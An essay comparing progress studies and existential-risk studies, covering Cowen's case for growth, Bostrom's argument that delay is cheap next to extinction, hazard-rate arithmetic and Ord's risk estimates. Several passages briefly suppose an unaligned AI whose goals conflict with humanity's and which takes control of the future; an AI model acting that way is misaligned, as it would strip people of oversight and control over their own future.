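# Progress Studies and Existential-Risk Studies on Speed versus Safety

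## What the two movements are and what they dispute

Progress studies is an intellectual movement that tries to explain and speed up advances in science, technology and living standards. Existential-risk studies is a field that researches events that could end humanity's future, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and ways to prevent them. People in both camps tend to think that the technological progress of the last two centuries did humanity enormous good. But progress advocates now give priority to faster science, technology and growth, while existential-risk scholars give priority to preventing a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, even if prevention means delay. For some years the disagreement took place mostly in essays and blog posts, but the pace of AI development has since made it a policy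 dispute.

### Progress studies

The name "progress studies" dates from July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in *The Atlantic*. Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), Cowen's excerpt from the essay, defines progress as the "combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen and Collison complained that nobody studied this combination as a whole. Someone who wants to know how to find and train talented students, for instance, has to gather the answer from psychometrics, sociology, anthropology, education research and economics, whose practitioners do not necessarily attend the same conferences or read the same journals.

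In a passage that New Savanna's *a call for progress studies* (2019) reproduces, Collison and Cowen also observed that a few small places have produced a large share of the discoveries that raised living standards everywhere. They asked why Silicon Valley arose in California rather than Japan or Boston, and whether people could deliberately create the conditions that produce such places. They therefore compared the proposed field to medicine rather than biology, because it was meant to treat as well as to understand. Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) quotes their hope that it would "concoct policies and prescriptions" for generating more progress.

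The economist Diane Coyle (2019) reported that the essay met a "flurry of righteous indignation" from scholars who pointed to the large existing literature. Cowen replied that the essay discussed antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. The critics had a fair point about novelty, since economists have long studied innovation, but a large literature can still be scattered, and much of this one does not aim to speed innovation up.

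Progress studies became more a movement than an academic discipline. Its best-known organiser is Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and startup founder who began the blog *The Roots of Progress* in 2017. The blog became a nonprofit in August 2021 and took the name Roots of Progress Institute after starting a fellowship for writers in 2023. Collison and Cowen advise it. Sam Bowman, Saloni Dattani, Ben Southwood and Nick Whitaker founded the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2020, and Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded a think tank, the Institute for Progress, in 2021. A supporter quoted on the Roots of Progress fellowship page imagined Crawford's organisation training writers, the magazine bringing their ideas to a large audience, and the think tank turning those ideas into policy and eventually law. All three are partners in a conference that the Roots of Progress Institute has scheduled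 for 8–11 October 2026 in Berkeley, with about 400 attendees expected.

Crawford sets out three premises of progress studies in *Progress, humanism, agency*, published by The Roots of Progress. The first is the historical fact that material living standards have improved enormously in about 200 years. The second is humanism, which measures progress by human well-being, and the third is agency, the belief that people can shape their future. Cowen makes the fullest moral argument for growth in his book *Stubborn Attachments*.

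Worry drives the movement as much as these beliefs do. Its members think progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970 and that the slowdown may continue. The evidence for a slowdown is contested. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive over time. Other researchers have found that handling the citation data differently can eliminate or even reverse the decline.

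### Existential-risk studies

The founding thought experiment of existential-risk studies comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Survivors could rebuild, civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, so killing everyone would prevent nearly all of human history.

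Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His *Existential Risks* limits the term to dangers that are both global in scope and terminal in severity. According to Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study such risks. A Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later opened at Cambridge.

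An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of the definition matters for what follows. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguished four ways in which the future could be lost:

- humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible;
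- humanity survives but never reaches that level, because it collapses without recovering, collapses again and again, or levels off (permanent stagnation);
- humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed;
- humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so our species evolving into another would not in itself count as an existential catastrophe. Neither would a collapse from which people recovered, however many died. His categories of existential catastrophe include both extinction and permanent stagnation, which is the most extreme form of what progress advocates fear.

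The field grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good with limited money and time. Clara Collier, editor in chief of *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the movement, dates effective altruism's beginnings to roughly 2007–2009 and describes several strands that were separate at first. William MacAskill and Toby Ord at Oxford were encouraging people to donate to fight global poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were building GiveWell, which searches for the most effective charities. Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson on whether superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The strands influenced one another but never fully merged, and many effective altruists still work on malaria or farm animals.

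### The hazard rate

Much of the argument between the two sides concerns how risk adds up over time. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant h, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, through two years with probability (1 − h)², and through T years with probability (1 − h) to the power of T. When h is small, the last expression is very close to e to the power of −hT. When the rate varies, one adds up the yearly rates to get the cumulative risk H, and the probability of survival is

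S = exp(−H).

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard H over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The chance of survival S is exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Over 1,000 years, H is 1 and S falls to about 37%. Over 10,000 years, H is 10 and S is about 1 in 22,000.

The rate in this example is close to what people in the field have proposed. Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for this century fairly typical among people who had studied the question. A steady risk of roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a year would produce those totals. He added that the estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

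The formula shows that a very long future requires the hazard rate to fall far below 0.1% at some point and stay there. Faster progress might change the rate itself or the number of years humanity spends exposed to a high one.

### A car on the highway

In 2021 Crawford tried to find the crux of the disagreement by comparing humanity to passengers in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides agree that the trip is good and that going faster would be better, as long as the car does not crash. Existential-risk scholars think the car is out of control and want better steering before anyone accelerates, and perhaps want to slow down in the meantime. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing and want to accelerate; they would welcome better steering but consider it secondary. Some other passengers shout for the car to slow down or turn around, and a few are trying to sabotage it.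 Crawford thought that existential-risk scholars paid these people far too little attention.

The car analogy is weak because it treats speed and steering as separate controls. Crawford was not convinced that slowing down reduces risk. Humanity might need more knowledge, infrastructure and wealth to avoid the crash, in which case accelerating is a way of steering. He also could not tell whether existential-risk scholars had any limit on what they would sacrifice for a little more safety. If faster growth could end poverty a century sooner, he argued, then failing to speed up should itself count as something close to a global catastrophe.

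Max Daniel, who worked with Ord at the Future of Humanity Institute, had shortly before written his own comparison, which he called somewhat cartoonish. In it, he said that the two sides mostly agree about the past, and that both see the Industrial Revolution as a huge and underrated gain for human well-being. Effective altruists would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb as turning points, because they gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Some would also add factory farming, as progress that benefited some and was horrific for others.

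The two movements disagree about the future. Progress advocates fear that ideas are getting harder to find and that growth may soon end. Existential-risk scholars expect progress to continue and probably to accelerate, mainly through AI, and fear that people will mismanage it. They think progress advocates are too indiscriminate in their optimism. Progress advocates suspect that the risks these scholars fear are not real, or that little can be done about them except to encourage innovation in general. Daniel still judged the two outlooks closer to each other than either is to any other popular worldview, and Crawford called his summary a good characterisation. Daniel acknowledged that he had left out most of the differences in underlying ethics.

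### What the *Asterisk* dialogue added

In June 2024, *Asterisk* published *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange of letters in which Collier and Crawford discussed their ethics. Crawford said that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He wants to live in a world of progress and wants the same for everyone he cares about, now or in the future. Collier described herself as an altruist and close to a utilitarian, but not a longtermist, someone who puts great weight on the far future. She does not know what the world will look like in a million years and doubts that she has good ways to influence it. She takes catastrophic risk seriously because of technologies that could arrive in the next few decades.

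They also differed on how much can be known about the future. Crawford reported that progress advocates distrust models that extrapolate far beyond their data, and that they prefer not to give a probability for something like an AI catastrophe when there are too many unknowns. Collier conceded that such figures can give a false sense of rigour. But she answered that the arguments about AI mostly start from specific observations about existing systems and look a few years or decades ahead, and that calling the matter unknowable is itself a strong claim. Her reply is an argument against refusing to forecast at all, but it does not show that any particular estimate is reliable.

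Crawford contrasted how the two movements see progress itself. He said effective altruists tend to treat it as nearly unstoppable, so that an all-out effort to slow it might gain a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. Progress advocates treat it as fragile, because inventive periods before the Industrial Revolution were brief and nothing guarantees that the present one will last. They therefore see far more danger in slowing progress than people who think it is nearly unstoppable.

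Collier objected that this leaves out a third option, differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Crawford accepted the idea in principle, but he heard it praised in the abstract far more often than he saw it worked out for a specific field. Without that detail, he thought, it turned into generic calls to pause, as was then happening with AI. Collier pointed to work that involves building things, such as security protocols for DNA synthesis machines and monitoring of wastewater for viruses. Both favoured germicidal ultraviolet light. Effective altruists value it as a defence against engineered pandemics, while Crawford had promoted it because ordinary respiratory disease lowers productivity.

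### Accelerationism and degrowth

Outsiders often confuse each movement with a more extreme group. Accelerationists, in the sense used in technology circles since about 2022, want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible, and regard most restraint as harmful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known advocate of this view. Some progress advocates hold similar views, but progress studies does not imply accelerationism. Crawford, for example, wants thorough testing of AI models before release, monitoring afterwards, and advance planning for more dangerous systems. He opposes licences for chips or training runs and any new agency that must approve models before release. He has also said that a short moratorium on work in a particular field can make sense, as it has once or twice in genetics. He calls for "active optimism", by which he means treating risks as problems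 to solve and not assuming that progress is automatically good.

Most existential-risk scholars, unlike advocates of degrowth, do not want rich economies to produce and consume less. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) argued against stopping technological progress for five reasons. First, some technologies reduce the risks that other technologies or nature create. Second, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. Third, people may have reasons for action other than minimising existential risk. Fourth, an attempt to halt progress would probably fail, and it could easily raise the total risk by causing conflict or by leading some parties to withdraw while others carried on. Fifth, other ways of reducing risk take fewer resources. He made an exception for particular technologies, such as biological weapons. Progress advocates could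 agree with nearly all of this.

The two movements also share some people and funders. According to EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress*, Crawford's organisation has received funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and from Open Philanthropy, which Collier calls the biggest funder in effective altruism.

### Where they part

With so much in common, the dispute comes down to a limited number of questions. Some are questions of fact:

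- Is progress slowing and easily lost, or will it accelerate whatever anyone does?
- How high is the hazard rate now, and can anyone estimate it well enough to act on?
- Does faster development raise the cumulative risk, by bringing dangerous technologies sooner, or lower it, by bringing defences and wealth sooner?
- Does safety come mainly from general technical progress, or does it need separate and deliberate work?
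- Can people tell in advance which technologies to speed up and which to hold back?
- Would a slowdown end when its purpose was served, or could it harden into permanent stagnation?

The others are questions of value, and no measurement of the hazard rate would settle them:

- Do possible future people count, including those who will exist only if humanity survives, or only people who exist or will exist anyway?
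- Should well-being count for less merely because it comes later?
- How much weight belongs to a very small chance of a vast loss? Crawford distrusts any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number, whereas Bostrom's case for priority relies on such products.
- How much poverty, disease and early death among people now alive would be an acceptable price for a given reduction in existential risk?

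## The case for economic growth as the main duty to the future

Cowen worked on *Stubborn Attachments* for about twenty years before Stripe Press published it in October 2018. In it he argues that people who take the future as seriously as the present should make economic growth their main political goal. The title refers to sustainable growth and absolute human rights, the two things he thinks a society should refuse to give up.

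### The steps of the argument

Cowen starts from an old puzzle in economics: nearly every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. In a January 2019 summary for the online journal *Cato Unbound*, Cowen argued that this puzzle hardly matters when the difference in wealth is large. Almost everyone would be better off in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in today's Denmark than in the Denmark of 1930. If a much richer society is better for nearly everyone, people have good reason to choose policies that lead to one, even if some lose out along the way.

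Cowen also claims that well-being does not matter less just because it comes later. The discount rate on well-being need not be exactly zero for his argument, as long as the chance to bring about a much better future carries decisive weight in present choices. The claim is about well-being, not money, so firms can still discount their cash flows. Since growth compounds, a small change in its rate makes an enormous difference to people living a century or more from now, and Cowen concludes that society should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth.

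Cowen's measure of growth, "Wealth Plus", is broader than gross domestic product (GDP). He explained in an interview, Reason's *Tyler Cowen*, that it counts leisure time, which GDP leaves out. It also includes the environment and social goods that the official figures miss. Cowen is a pluralist, meaning he thinks several things are good in themselves, and he values wealth partly because richer societies also have more creativity, discovery and tolerance.

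In Cowen's argument, rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth. Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments* quotes the rule from his book: "Inviolable human rights, where applicable, should constrain the quest for higher economic growth." Cowen calls these rights "binding and absolute" but does not list them. He means clear cases such as torturing and killing innocent people, and he describes the topic of rights as a placeholder in the argument.

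Cowen's practical conclusions are less radical than his premises suggest. He favours a largely capitalist economy in which government supplies public goods, including environmental protection. He supports redistribution that raises growth, such as programmes against malnutrition, and opposes redistribution that lowers it. He thinks individuals should work hard, save, look after their families and give somewhat more to others than they do now. The philosopher Peter Singer asks for far greater material sacrifice, but Cowen answers that no society has run on such principles, whereas parts of East Asia have successfully pursued maximum growth.

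Nobody can foresee what a given act will do in 80 years, and even stopping at a traffic light changes which children people later conceive. Cowen responds that a large enough goal outweighs this uncertainty, and that good institutions and norms are likely to help in many different futures.

### What compounding does

Income that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^T times its starting level after T years. Over 100 years, growth of 1% a year multiplies income by 2.7, while growth of 3% multiplies it by 19. If two equally rich countries grow at these rates, their incomes differ by only 2% after one year, but after a century the faster-growing country is seven times as rich.

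Cowen notes that South Korea in the early 1960s was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa. He also notes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended the period with Mexico's standard of living. Over those 120 years, one point a year compounds to a factor of about 3.3. With an extra two points a year, a country would after about 55 years be three times as rich as it would otherwise have been.

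These figures all depend on the growth rate staying higher for decades. Many reforms don't raise it for that long. A reform that raises income by 1% once, without changing the growth rate afterward, will leave people 1% richer a century later. That lasting benefit is large when added up over billions of people, but it is much smaller than the difference between 2.7 and 19.

The benefit also has to last. Cowen compares a well-run economy to the "Crusonia plant", which the economist Frank Knight imagined as a crop that grows forever without tending. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen argued that gains persist because most new ideas do not disappear, and that regions that did well centuries ago tend to do well now. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was then director of research at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation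 that gives career advice. Cowen told him that if people a thousand years ago had accepted growth one point lower, everyone today would live in extreme poverty. This example is too strong, because one point a year over a thousand years compounds to a factor of about 21,000, far more than the gap between medieval and modern incomes. Growth at modern rates is only about two centuries old, and Cowen himself says the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress reverses and its gains prove temporary.

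### What counts as wealth, and which policies follow

A Cato Institute review of *Stubborn Attachments* objects that people will not agree on what Wealth Plus means. It relies on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Cowen responds by resting his case on differences so large that nearly everyone ranks them the same way. This works for comparing Denmark with Burkina Faso, but it helps much less with choosing between slightly faster growth and slightly cleaner air, or between higher output and longer holidays, and most policy decisions involve these smaller differences.

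The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book *Stubborn Attachments* in November 2018 under the same title. He accepts its two main claims, that people should care more about the distant future and that long-run growth is a robust way to help it. But he doubts that the book will persuade anyone who disagrees. Most people act as if they care little about the distant future, and such preferences can be consistent. Some readers think that the bad trends of recent centuries outweigh the good ones. Future technologies that speed up population growth could also make the economy larger without making people richer.

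Hanson's main complaint is that Cowen avoids the hard choices. Wealth Plus includes any good thing a reader might worry about losing, and unspecified rights can block any policy that looks ugly. The book's recommendations amount to more investment, more concern for growth and more attention to the fragility of civilisation. Hanson lists policies that would favour the long run and asks whether readers would accept them. Governments could stop taxing bequests and let inequality rise. They could make it easier to fire workers, stop protecting dying industries, or give members of Congress twenty-year terms. They could allow investment funds to reinvest their returns for centuries, until the funds own most of the world's assets. He also asks about letting people sell themselves into slavery.

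Cowen replied on Twitter that he had already publicly supported much of the list, though not presidents for life, another of Hanson's provocations. He wanted readers to stop obsessing over particular policies and think at a broader level. That is a fair description of a work of moral philosophy, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point. A person can agree that growth matters enormously and still reject every measure that would require sacrifice to raise it.

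### Why progress advocates want to speed growth up

Progress advocates believe that growth is neither fast nor secure. If it were both, the argument would give little reason to change anything. In an earlier book, *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen argued that the United States had been in a slowdown since 1973. As the Interfluidity blog post *On Tyler Cowen's "Great Stagnation"* summarises his explanation, median household income grew more slowly than expected because technological change slowed and the country had used up its "low-hanging fruit", the easy gains from earlier advantages and inventions. Crawford counts public attitudes to progress among the major causes of the slowdown. In *The Complacent Class*, Cowen blames people who settle for doing well enough and take too few risks.

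When Wiblin asked whether growth could become fast enough to be destabilising, Cowen saw no sign that it was near that speed. He pointed to the American economy of 2018, which was growing by 2.7% a year despite a strong labour market and a large fiscal stimulus, whereas many earlier recoveries had reached 4% or more.

These numbers are weak evidence about technology. Median income can stall because the gains go to richer households, and GDP can slow because the workforce grows more slowly, even when invention continues at the same pace. Cowen also thinks that growth comes in spurts, each following a technology with very wide uses, such as machines powered by fossil fuels. He told Wiblin that the next spurt might come from the internet and artificial intelligence but had not yet arrived. On that view, the slowdown could be temporary. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he dated the start of the current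 slow period to about 1973 and said he still expected steady growth over centuries, provided that institutions stay reasonably liberal.

Progress advocates also think that growth is easier to act on than rare disasters. Cowen called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue" and encouraged people to work on them. But he did not know what anyone other than a president or a legislator should do to limit nuclear war, and he was not sure that disarmament was the answer. Most people can work on growth, measure it and notice when they are failing. Cowen saw terrorism as an example of how poorly people predict rare events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people expected frequent further attacks, including simple ones with guns in shopping centres, but these did not follow. Crawford refuses to put probabilities on outcomes with too many unknowns, which leads to the same preference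 for growth.

Wiblin replied that people already have a strong financial incentive to pursue growth, while very few work on preventing a war between great powers. One more person may therefore achieve more in the neglected field, even if success there is harder to measure. Cowen's claim about growth is also weaker than it first appears, because he concedes that economists know fairly well which policies damage growth but are much less certain which ones raise it. In a deliberately simplified example, he imagines backing a plan with a 2% chance of being right because every rival plan has a 1% chance. If that is anywhere near the truth, growth may be hard to speed up even though it is easy to measure.

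### What "sustainable" means when growth and safety conflict

Cowen does take catastrophe into account. Early drafts of the book had much more on existential risk, but he cut this material over several years as other authors, beginning with Richard Posner, covered it. He never repudiated it, and the concern remains in the word "sustainable", which means that growth ending in collapse does not count as success.

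He expects growth and stability to usually go together. A society that stays poor may fall to a richer invader, and many past societies collapsed because they could not cope with drought or failing harvests. He thinks that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would fall or lose their freedom, and there would be less money for science, including defence against asteroids. Wiblin accepted that zero growth would be dangerous, but he pointed out that this supports only enough growth to keep a society stable and hopeful, and does not show that 8% growth is safer than 4%.

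Wiblin also worried that growth increases technological power faster than it increases the wisdom needed to control that power. Cowen thought the reverse was happening. He said that most recent world growth came from better management and institutions, especially in China and India, and only a small part from new technology. This is somewhat reassuring about catch-up growth, but less so about the frontier inventions that progress advocates most want to speed up, since new dangers would come from those inventions.

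In his response to Cowen for Cato Unbound, the economist Eli Dourado tested the word "sustainable" with a gamble. Suppose that an action had an even chance of tripling the world's wealth at once or of destroying civilisation. The expected result is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5,

a gain of 50%. Someone who maximised expected wealth would take the bet, and would take it again after winning. After ten rounds expected wealth would be about 58 times its starting level, but the chance that civilisation still existed would be 1 in 1,024. Nearly all the expected gain would lie in one very unlikely outcome.

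Dourado assumed that Cowen would refuse, and asked what rule would explain the refusal. Society might judge any gamble that could destroy civilisation by its worst outcome alone, and judge all other gambles by their expected value. But many actions carry a tiny chance of contributing to disaster, so this rule could forbid almost everything. Society might instead build risk aversion into Wealth Plus, but then someone has to say how much. Dourado added that the answer might depend on how common civilisations are in the universe, because one civilisation among many would be more replaceable.

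Cowen, in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, answered that good institutions are the best recipe for both growth and stability, and that improving them covers most practical cases. He admitted that the two goals will sometimes conflict and wrote, "I do not offer any solution to that problem in my book". He would place special weight on the costs of extinction rather than maximise the expected value of civilisation, and he would turn down a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49 in his favour. He said his arguments apply best to outcomes within the range of current growth trajectories.

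The reply is convincing where a policy serves both goals, as less corrupt courts or cleaner air probably would. But existential-risk scholars are concerned with the remaining cases, in which a powerful new technology could bring large gains and also carries some chance of ruin. Cowen gives extinction special weight without saying how much, so readers cannot work out from his principle how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk.

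### How long civilisation has to last

Cowen is more pessimistic about the very long run than many existential-risk scholars. On Conversations with Tyler, he called the chance of humanity dying out within a century extremely small. Over a thousand years, he saw at least a 10% chance of a collapse, short of extinction, into a much poorer and more violent world. He thought the chance of a nuclear exchange within 30 years could easily be 5%. He argued that wars keep recurring and destructive power may become cheap and portable, so something terrible will happen over a long enough period. He did not expect people ever to leave the galaxy, or perhaps even the solar system.

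A 10% chance per thousand years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.01% a year, or an average wait of about 9,500 years before a collapse. This fits the 10,000-year horizon Cowen used as an example in the same interview. In a lecture at Stanford he guessed that advanced civilisation would last only about another 600 or 700 years, and he later described an estimate of this order as half joking and half serious. An average wait of 650 years implies a hazard rate of about 0.15% a year, which is within the range implied by Bostrom's figures. Cowen can therefore agree with existential-risk scholars about the present danger, but unlike them he expects no lasting fall in the rate.

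A calculation shows why a short horizon favours growth. If living standards level off once income has risen a thousandfold, a society growing at 2% a year reaches that point in about 349 years, and one growing at 3% in about 234. The faster-growing society therefore enjoys the highest standard for an extra 115 years.

| How long civilisation lasts | The extra 115 years as a share of the whole |
|---|---|
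| 650 years | 18% |
| 10,000 years | 1.2% |
| 1 million years | 0.01% |

The extra point of growth is a very large gain if humanity has 650 years left, but if it has a million, the gain is worth no more than cutting the risk of early extinction by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Cowen told Wiblin that even 10,000 years is long enough for the results of higher growth to dominate the moral calculation. That is doubtful in this example, because cutting the risk of early extinction by little more than one percentage point would be worth as much as the extra growth.

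Cowen rejects the assumption that progress will level off, because he expects the world to end first. But growth of 3% a year for 10,000 years would multiply income by about 10^128, and the observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms, so some levelling off within that period is very hard to avoid. Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a summary of a seminar Cowen gave, reports that he accepts that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, and that he says his model suits people who expect civilisation to have a shorter lifespan.

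Cowen's argument also weakens if the time horizon is too short. If civilisation is likely to end soon, or if history runs in cycles and gains do not last, growth has too little time to compound. Cowen told Wiblin that growth would then no longer settle what to do, and people would have to fall back on plain rules of right and wrong. He regards this pessimism as the main rival to his view and does not claim to have refuted it. He thinks a modest chance of lasting progress would be enough to support his view, because so much depends on it. But he worried that if the chance were only about 1%, he would be offering a version of Pascal's wager, in which a huge prize outweighs a tiny probability. Hanson likewise argues that policy built around a tiny chance of eternal growth will very probably look like a huge mistake later. The case for putting growth first is therefore strongest if civilisation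 lasts for centuries, which is long enough for growth to compound but not so long that survival outweighs everything else.

Wiblin pointed out that a high yearly risk makes the expected future shorter but also leaves more risk to remove. Cowen agreed but doubted that people have the means to remove it. He imagined being 70% confident that the world would survive only if everyone lived like Tolkien's hobbits. He said that no one could create such a society without brutal totalitarian rule, and that the attempt might hasten a nuclear war. He would rather make nuclear weapons and their warning systems safer.

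## The case for survival before speed

Existential-risk scholars share much of Cowen's reasoning about the future, but they think civilisation could last for millions or billions of years. Over such a span, whether people survive matters much more than when they become rich.

### What delay costs

The best-known statement of this view starts out as an argument for speed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later than it could. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported people. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10^42 computing operations per second out of each star, and he put the human brain at about 10^17 operations per second. If simulated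 minds can live worthwhile lives, the supercluster could support

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

of them at once. At roughly one life per century, a century's delay forgoes about 10^38 lives, which is on the order of 10^29 every second. Bostrom repeated the sum for readers who doubt that a mind can run on a computer. With ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay still forgoes more than ten trillion lives.

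On these figures, speeding up technology by a single second looks better than almost any charity. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because extinction would forfeit the whole of this future and a delay forfeits only a little of it. Suppose the future would last T years, each equally valuable, and humanity has a probability S of surviving to enjoy it. A policy that costs D years of delay but raises the probability of survival by Δ is worth adopting if

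(S + Δ) × (T − D) > S × T,

which means that D must be less than ΔT ÷ (S + Δ). Since S + Δ cannot exceed 1, this limit is never lower than ΔT. For a future of a billion years and a gain of one percentage point, ΔT is 10 million years. Bostrom accordingly wrote that one percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same formula, a ten-year delay pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about one in 100 million.

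The formula treats a delay only as a late start. It assumes that waiting creates no new dangers and that progress resumes afterwards. It also assumes that an earlier start would add years to the future, an assumption Ord examined in a later paper on advancing progress.

In 2021 a commenter on *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, the post in which Crawford introduced his car analogy, used the analogy to explain how the two groups' attitudes differ. Progress advocates seemed to the commenter to treat the drive as a holiday, with limited time and many sights to see, while many existential-risk scholars treat it as a move to a new home where the family will live forever. People moving house want to arrive, but they have little reason to drive dangerously to get there a day early.

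### Whose lives count

Bostrom said that his argument presupposes an aim of maximising total well-being. It relies on the impersonal view that a happy person who would otherwise never have existed adds to the value of the world. People need not judge acts only by total well-being, as utilitarians do, to accept it. Bostrom thought the argument would also persuade those who value friendship, character or beauty, as long as they don't discount a person's good because many others are well off or because it comes later.

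Bostrom reached a different result for the person-affecting view, which considers only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. He put the loss at an average of 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive. He called this a disaster about as large as world poverty, hunger or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

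That assumes nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from an advanced civilisation. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as a cure for ageing, below about 1%. If some living people could gain enormously long and good lives, a person-affecting utilitarian has a strong reason to want technology quickly, before those people die. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of death from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. He returned to this comparison in a 2026 paper. Crawford said he was more sympathetic to the person-affecting view, and that this might be why he leaned towards speed.

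### Ord's estimates of the risk

The argument for caution has little practical force unless the risk is substantial. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the field's most cited estimates of that risk. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through most of them with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
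|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
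| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Ord uses "unaligned AI" mainly to mean a system that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. It accounts for more than half of his estimate of total existential risk.

Ord estimated natural risks from humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the extinction risk had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this kind of reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) to conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

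No such record exists for technologies that are new or not yet invented, so the larger figures rest on judgement. Ord reached his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two estimates, a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics about 300 times as high as the risk from natural ones because the makers of a weapon might be trying to kill everyone, whereas a natural pathogen evolves to spread and gains nothing from wiping out its hosts. This is a good reason to rate the engineered risk higher, but it does not establish the specific figure of 1 in 30, and Ord did not claim that it did. He told interviewers that he published figures because words such as "serious" would leave readers guessing whether he meant one in ten or one in a million.

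Ord's estimate of one in six already accounts for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. If humanity kept mostly ignoring the dangers, he would put the risk at about one in three. Spread evenly over a century, these risks correspond to hazard rates of about 0.18% and 0.41% a year.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher connected with Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, found even that margin surprisingly narrow and thought several orders of magnitude might be more appropriate. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the academic literature, considered it reasonable to regard the numbers as partly guesswork. It also cited the specialists Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who called the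 chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low but did not rule it out.

Other surveys have produced similar figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that a 2008 survey of specialists gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. So Ord is not an outlier, but the respondents had no more data on past extinctions than he did, and some may have influenced one another.

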